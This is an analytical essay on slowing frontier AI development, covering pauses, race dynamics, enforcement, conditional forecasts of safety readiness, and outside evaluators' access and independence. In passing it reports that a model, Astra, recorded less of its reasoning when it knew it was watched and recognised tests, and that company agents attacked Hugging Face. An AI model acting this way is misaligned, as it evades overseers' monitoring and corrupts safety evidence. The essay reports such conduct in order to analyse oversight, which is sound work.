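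The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code that filters data, as it has for years. At the other, models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. The waiting period is meant to draw a line between the two. As a first step, Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, though its staff can still use the model for safety and security work during that time.

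In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. The total delay is then 6 × 14 = 84 days, or less than three months. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop the car.

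Even 84 days may be too many, because the company can continue capability research with its older models while it waits. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. Then:

delay per generation = waiting period × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model would double the pace, a 14-day wait sets progress back by only 7 days. The table shows the total delay over Häggström's six generations.

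| Waiting period | No research during the wait | New model doubles the pace | New model speeds research up by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 12 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 90 days | 18 months | 9 months | 3 months |

Only the longer waits come close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for, and only if little research happens in the meantime. But a waiting period slows progress most when a new model would speed it up most, which is useful in a safeguard against runaway self-improvement. It also gives testers a chance to find faults before the model works on its successor. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days partly to pressure from investors and competitors.

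Regulators could also limit the risk itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that outside assessors enforce a ceiling, such as a 1% existential risk per month. The group thinks a ceiling would probably be ideal but would take longer to prepare and could be hard to run competently. The example ceiling is also high, since a company that stayed just under it for a year would accumulate a risk of about 11%.

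### What the companies have held back

OpenAI slowed some of its work before Amodei published his first essay. In August 2026 it said its unreleased model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause in training its latest models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI then halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised concerns.

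| Company and date | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | A few weeks, until August 28 |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date given |
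| Anthropic, November | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days after training |

The fixed-length pauses lasted weeks, while much of the safety work in earlier examples takes a year or more. A pause that short can give a company time to finish a project that is nearly done, but it can't make up for starting a long project late. If Anthropic's six-week delay pushed automated AI research from mid-February 2027 to the end of March, the company's security hardening would still be three months late.

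It also matters whether the company has solved the problem by the time the pause ends. The pause gave OpenAI time to improve security and test Astra, but 80,000 Hours reports that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Astra also often recognised tests, so neither its behaviour nor its written reasoning was reliable evidence. OpenAI released it although the testers could not vouch for its safety.

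The open-ended pauses could do more because they end when a condition is met, much like an if-then commitment. Anthropic says it will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. But it hasn't published a standard for "satisfied", so if training started in January, outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards were ready or the company was unwilling to wait longer.

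Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety work and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This helps safety measures get finished sooner, and it also slows the arrival of new capabilities because fewer people are working on them.

In June 2026, when Anthropic suggested slowing frontier AI development, Gary Marcus called it "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of the company's stock market listing, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports. That charge is weaker now that Anthropic has postponed launches. Amodei describes the delay as costly, which is plausible for a company that earns its money from new models. Investors seem not to have minded much. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8%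 in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay.

### Why companies do not wait alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its remaining promises to delay, like some of OpenAI's safety requirements, depend on what competitors do. Two companies with such rules can each go ahead because the other does, even if both would rather wait.

The top US companies are only a few months apart and, by Amodei's estimate, rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A company that pauses for longer than its lead falls behind. If all US companies together used up their lead over China, they would gain at most about a year, the low end of what Amodei wants. To gain more time, they would need China to slow down too, or they would need a wider lead. Amodei proposes both, with tighter controls on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft.

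The blogger Scott Alexander defends careful companies that stay in the race. Mowshowitz summarises and criticises his argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he wants the safest companies to be in front, so that they can use their lead to work on safety before less careful rivals catch up. A company that stops alone gives up that lead. A passage quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* shows that his second choice is for the most safety-minded companies to agree on a pause among themselves.

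Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that in practice this plan is almost the same as a nationalist one. In both, people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build something dangerous to have time to make it safe. Every company can reason this way about its rivals, and a race among companies that all want a safety lead brings the arrival date closer for everyone. Even when the plan works, it gains no more time for safety work than the length of the lead.

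Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one company stop its largest training runs, on terms that suit its own teams, and move staff to alignment and products. If other companies don't follow, it resumes. The company risks only part of its lead, and its rivals learn that it is willing to stop. Irving concedes that deciding when to end the pause would take judgement, because the evidence about whether others are following would be ambiguous, and companies don't usually act on ambiguous evidence.

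Industry leaders have said that they would slow down together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei's first essay, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a January 2026 interview that he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined (quoted in Shapira, *Special Report*). These statements commit them to little, since none of the three has to act until the others do. But if the leaders meant what they said, the main obstacle is coordination.

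### Whether anyone could enforce a slowdown

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026, before either essay. Its signatories include Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, because the world lacks them, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The ability to slow down together is therefore a safety measure that takes time to build. If the tools take two years, an agreement reached when the danger becomes obvious may come too late to enforce.

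One missing tool is a way to detect cheating on a speed limit for AI self-improvement. Amodei compares such a limit with the Cold War treaties on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks from outside exactly like one where a model is answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground, where nobody could detect them from a distance. Embedded evaluators could see what is happening inside US companies, but there is no equivalent for China.

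Measuring capability is hard even with full access. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, so it is hard to tell when a company has passed it. Amodei's waiting period would also require someone to rule on whether each model is "significantly" more capable than the last. In the second essay he credits OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A shared metric would help, but a model can improve greatly at AI research without predicting text much better.

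*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary debate on Astral Codex Ten, points out that most supporters of a pause propose a mutual one, so the common objection that China would race ahead applies only if the United States pauses alone. The supporter in the debate adds that China has more reason to accept because it is behind, and that each side could monitor the other's data centres. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. A model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, gives less reason for optimism about export controls. When the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up, the follower in the model stops because its fear of a catastrophe grows, not because it has fewer chips.

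The US government has not offered to enforce any of this. Within three days of the first essay, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Later in September, he and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocates outside evaluation but is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. That month, the US and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

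Even a law on Amodei's model might not be enough. Mowshowitz supports several parts of the model, including letting states go further than federal law, but he considers Anthropic's safety standard too low. His doubts concern superintelligence, since he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. If he is right, the rules could slow every company down and still let each of them reach superintelligence unprepared. He also points out that Anthropic need not lead the race to set an example, since Amodei admits that a company can do so from second place.

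### How much of the arrival date a company answers for

A company that trains its own models is responsible for when new capabilities arrive there. If automated AI research arrives at Anthropic before the hardening due in July 2027 is finished, it will be because Anthropic trained and used a model that could do it. Even if that model came earlier than expected, the company could have held it back. Anyone assessing the company's safety progress should therefore ask how likely it is to wait for its safety measures, as well as how soon they will be ready.

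Let q be the chance that a company whose measures are late would wait for them. Then:

chance of running its own model unprotected = chance of being late × (1 − q)

In the earlier example, Anna gave the invented company a 35% chance of being late with its safety measures and accepted at most 25%. She could call its programme adequate if she thought the company at least 29% likely to wait for them. Ben, who put the chance of being late at 57.5%, would need to think the company at least 57% likely to wait. But the wait has to last as long as the delay. Measures that miss an early-2027 arrival are two years late in this example, so a six-week pause would not count as waiting.

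The record so far doesn't justify a high value of q for waits of that length. OpenAI released Astra while its testers were still unsure, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Anthropic's recent delays count in its favour, particularly because its policy appears not to have required them. They show that it will give up weeks of its lead, which is some evidence that it would give up more, but no leading company is known to have waited a year.

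Rivals limit what waiting can achieve. If the leading company waits and its rivals carry on as before, the first crossing of the threshold by any company is delayed by the length of the wait or the company's lead, whichever is shorter. Suppose the leader's safety measures are six months late and an equally unprepared rival is two months behind. If the leader waits six months, the rival still crosses the threshold after two months and runs an unprotected model for the next four.

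The leader is responsible for the two months it can add and for whether its own model is safe when it runs. It isn't to blame for those four months, and it shouldn't get credit for preventing them. It is also partly responsible for how its conduct affects the rival. Announcing faster and faster progress may push the rival to hurry, while visibly stopping may make it easier for the rival to stop too.

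## How can a conditional judgement be written so that others can check it?

Others can check a judgement only if its author says in advance what would count against it. If someone writes only that Anthropic is "on track" with its security hardening, almost nothing that happens later could prove the sentence wrong. If Anthropic finishes two months after its target date of July 1, 2027, the author can say that the company was broadly on track. If automated AI research arrives in May 2027, before that date, the author can say that the sentence was only about the schedule.

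### Rewriting the sentence until it can be wrong

"Anthropic will finish its security hardening by July 1, 2027" is an improvement, because it will be true or false on July 2. But it doesn't address whether July is early enough.

"Anthropic will finish its security hardening before automated AI research arrives" connects the two dates, but it needs a test for whether each event has happened. Anthropic declared its own threshold for automated research met in November 2026, so by that test the sentence is already false. It could still come true by the stricter test that AI does nearly all of the company's research. Finishing is also hard to check, because Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list that outsiders can't see, and people could disagree about whether 60% is a strong majority.

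Even with both tests, the sentence is a flat prediction about two uncertain dates. The author should instead give the chance of being ready for each arrival date, the chance of each date, and the risk of lateness that is acceptable. Anna's judgement might then read:

"If AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research by June 30, 2027, there is a 5% chance that the company will have finished at least 80% of its hardening list by the time this happens. If it happens later, the chance is 95%. I put the chance of the early date at 25%, so the chance that the hardening will be late is 27.5%. I accept at most 25%, so the programme is inadequate. Clear signs that AI progress is slowing would change my mind."

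Anyone can challenge the numbers in this paragraph and redo the arithmetic. The table shows the same form filled in for Ben and Maria. It extends their early-2027 scenario to the end of June and merges the later ones, so that no arrival date falls between two scenarios.

| Entry | Ben | Anna | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI does all or nearly all of the work of Anthropic's researchers and engineers | Same | Same |
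| Test of the capability | METR's team inside Anthropic reports that it does, and since when | Same | Same |
| Measure | Anthropic's security hardening | Same | Same |
| Test of the measure | METR confirms that 80% of the list of December 1, 2026 is finished | Same | Same |
| Standard | At most a 25% chance of being late | Same | Same |
| Chance of being ready if the capability arrives by June 30, 2027 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
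| Chance of being ready if it arrives later | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that it arrives by June 30, 2027 | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| **Chance of being late** | **59%** | **27.5%** | **9.5%** |
| Verdict | Inadequate | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Evidence that would reverse it | Progress falls back to its old pace | Progress slows clearly | Progress triples its old pace |

The readers disagree only because they differ on how likely the capability is to arrive by June 30, 2027. If Ben also thought the company needed SL4 security, he would have to write that in the row for the measure, and Maria would see that they disagreed about that too.

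### How much evidence would change the verdict

The verdict changes when the chance of early arrival passes 22%, according to the break-even formula. Anna's estimate is just above 22%, while Ben's and Maria's are far from it on opposite sides. These distances can be measured by converting each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p). New evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the capability arrives early than if it arrives late.

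Ben's odds are 1.5 and the break-even odds are about 0.29, so he should change his verdict only if he sees evidence that is more than five times as likely under late arrival as under early arrival. Maria needs evidence that is about five times as likely under early arrival as under late arrival. For Anna, a factor of 1.2 is enough, so she should expect to change her verdict often and tell her readers that.

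The last row of the table should list evidence that somebody will publish. One candidate is METR's estimate of how fast benchmark scores are rising at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR found in November that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Maria could promise to raise her estimate of the chance of early arrival above 22% if METR reports a factor above 3 by the end of March. She should make the promise before METR publishes the figure, because afterwards she may find reasons to dismiss it.

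### Scoring the forecasts

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose one forecaster gives Anthropic a 70% chance of completing its "eyes on everything" monitoring by January 1, 2027, and another gives it 20%. If Anthropic misses the date, the first scores 0.7² = 0.49 and the second 0.2² = 0.04. If it meets the date, they score 0.09 and 0.64.

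Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating. If someone believes that the chance is q but states f, the expected score is:

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the first part is smallest when f = q. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% can expect a score of 0.21. If the same person says 100% to sound confident, the expected score worsens to 0.30.

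A single score is little evidence of how good a forecaster is, since events with a 30% chance happen quite often. Suppose one forecaster gave Anthropic a 70% chance of meeting each of two independent milestones, and another gave it 20%. If Anthropic met both, someone who had found the forecasters equally credible should now favour the first by about 12 to 1. If the forecasts had been 70% and 60%, the odds would be only about 1.4 to 1, and it would take many more milestones to tell the forecasters apart.

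### When the condition never occurs

Most of the form is harder to score. All three readers give a 5% chance that the hardening will be ready if automated AI research arrives by June 30, 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, nobody will ever be able to score that forecast. Ben puts the chance of that at 40%, and Maria at 95%. Someone who is sure that the condition won't occur could write 5% or 90% without expecting it to affect their score. The forecast for later arrival may be scored eventually, but if Maria is right, that could be in 2033.

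The arrival date itself has no such problem. On July 1, 2027, everyone can score the readers' forecasts of early arrival:

| Forecast of early arrival | Score if the capability has arrived | Score if it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Anna, 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Maria, 5% | 0.90 | 0.003 |

Another option is to score forecasts of the combined event that the capability arrives by June 30 and the hardening isn't ready. Ben gives this 57%, Anna about 24% and Maria about 5%. These forecasts can always be scored, but if the capability doesn't arrive, Maria scores well even if she was completely wrong about Anthropic's security.

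The best remedy is to add earlier milestones that don't depend on the capability arriving. For the hardening, the readers could forecast whether Anthropic will have finished 40% of the list by the end of January and 60% by the end of April. Anthropic or METR would have to publish the percentages, but an attacker could learn little from them about which weaknesses remain. If the company had finished only 20% by April, all three readers would have reason to lower the 95% they gave for later arrival, or at least to expect a delay.

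Milestones test a judgement only if they depend on the same things as the outcome that matters. A forecaster who is good at predicting software deadlines may be poor at predicting whether a company can keep out a foreign state. A company can also miss several milestones for the same reason. If Anthropic moved its security engineers to other work, it might miss three dates, and readers would learn little more about a forecaster from the three misses than from one.

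Forecasters also need a rule for goals that the company changes. Anthropic retired its alignment goal after the target date, so someone who had forecast success could have argued that the question no longer applied. The simplest approach is to agree beforehand to count a retired goal as missed and to score a reworded goal by its old wording. Readers should also date their own forms and keep the old versions when they change a number.

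### What the published ratings leave blank

Several organisations already assess AI companies' safety plans, and their work can fill in parts of the form.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of 12 companies' policies contain each of nine elements. All 12 describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, 11 cover the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development. METR doesn't grade the policies, so a firm promise counts the same as a loose one. The counts also go out of date. The survey covers a version of Anthropic's policy that included a pledge to pause, which the company dropped two months later.

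*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, which suggests that companies could do much better without inventing new practices.

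Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it accepts, which is their most relevant finding for a conditional judgement. Unless a company defines that level, an outsider can't apply the company's own standard and has to supply one, as Anna does with her 25%. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they assessed what companies have written, which may differ from what the companies do. Their scores are therefore more useful for the form's rows on the measure and the standard than for judging the chance of being ready.

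That chance also depends on who can waive a safeguard. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by strength, from those that allow an action to those that encourage, request or demand it. They found none that demanded the evaluation of any risk. The framework lets OpenAI's chief executive reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group or decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, but the chief executive was helping to lead that committee when the paper was written.

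They also compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk and found that it gave low priority to evaluating 21 of them. This is less serious than it sounds, because many of the 21, such as unfair discrimination and environmental harm, lie outside the framework's purpose of preventing sudden, severe harm. Their test for what counts as a demand is also so strict that hardly any voluntary policy could pass it. But their point about the chief executive matters for a forecast. If a safeguard has a 90% chance of being built in time, and the company then has a 20% chance of waiving it, the chance that it will be working is 72%.

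The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year to put reputational pressure on companies. In summer 2026, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. According to Axios, the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

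None of the four assessments appears to include a forecast of when dangerous capabilities will arrive. METR's counts and the analysis by Coggins and colleagues don't need one, because they describe what a document contains. The index needs one most, at least for its existential safety grades, because averaging grades from reviewers with different forecasts hides how those forecasts affected the grades. The institute could ask each reviewer to grade every company twice, once assuming that automated AI research arrives by the end of 2027 and once for 2033. If a reviewer's two grades matched, readers would know that the reviewer's objections didn't depend on timing.

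### Who could fill in the missing entries

Outside reviewers have already checked some of the relevant facts. According to its own list of publications, METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents in March 2026, and ran a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research in the autumn. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. These results are better evidence for forecasting whether monitoring will be ready than a company's statement that the system exists.

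But reviewers on short visits depend on what the company gives them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

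A company can also influence which findings are published. METR didn't need companies' approval to publish its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but any company could withdraw without readers knowing, until it agreed to the use of its private information. A company with bad results would have had the strongest reason to withdraw.

Law could remove the need for an invitation, but the laws that Stelling and colleagues describe deal mainly with disclosure. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give their frameworks to its AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. A regulator could more easily enforce a goal with a date and a test than a promise of safeguards "as appropriate". Court cases may also reveal evidence.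 In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Auditors with a legal right to inspect AI companies would be the closest equivalent to financial auditors. Amodei's outline for legislation includes auditing. Until a law requires it, embedded evaluators have the best access, on terms that the companies negotiate.

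| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company computers, office space and internal tools | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | A narrow review | Anthropic must approve publication |
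| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people inside OpenAI for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI, Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and results, for six weeks | No publication of results about internal-only models |
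| OpenAI, Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced in October, is the strongest of these. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The arrangement should let METR confirm how much of the hardening list Anthropic has finished, which is why the three readers name METR in their form. METR's November findings on the speed-up came from a separate, earlier arrangement, under which Anthropic redacted much more.

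OpenAI's agreements, signed on November 16, are harder to use for this purpose. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes them and praises the choice of evaluators, but points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired consider the terms a retreat from Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements do prevent OpenAI from demanding a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and they allow Apollo to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way.

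### What threatens the evaluators' independence

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But unlike banks, which can't choose or dismiss their examiners, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and an evaluator who publishes something damaging may not get access to the next model. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

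This pressure already seems to have some effect. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from redactions, nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators had influenced their decisions. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on October 5, although Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. The measures discussed included having company employees watch the evaluators work.

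METR has less financial reason to please AI companies than a commercial auditor does. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might buy it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour.

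More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. It would also help if someone other than a company's managers could call in a reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, but had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz.

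Readers can record on the form who supplied the evidence for each entry. If METR inspects Anthropic's systems and finds 80% of the hardening finished, that entry depends on METR's competence and independence. If METR only repeats Anthropic's figure, the entry still depends on Anthropic, and a cautious reader should lower their estimate of the chance that the company will be ready.
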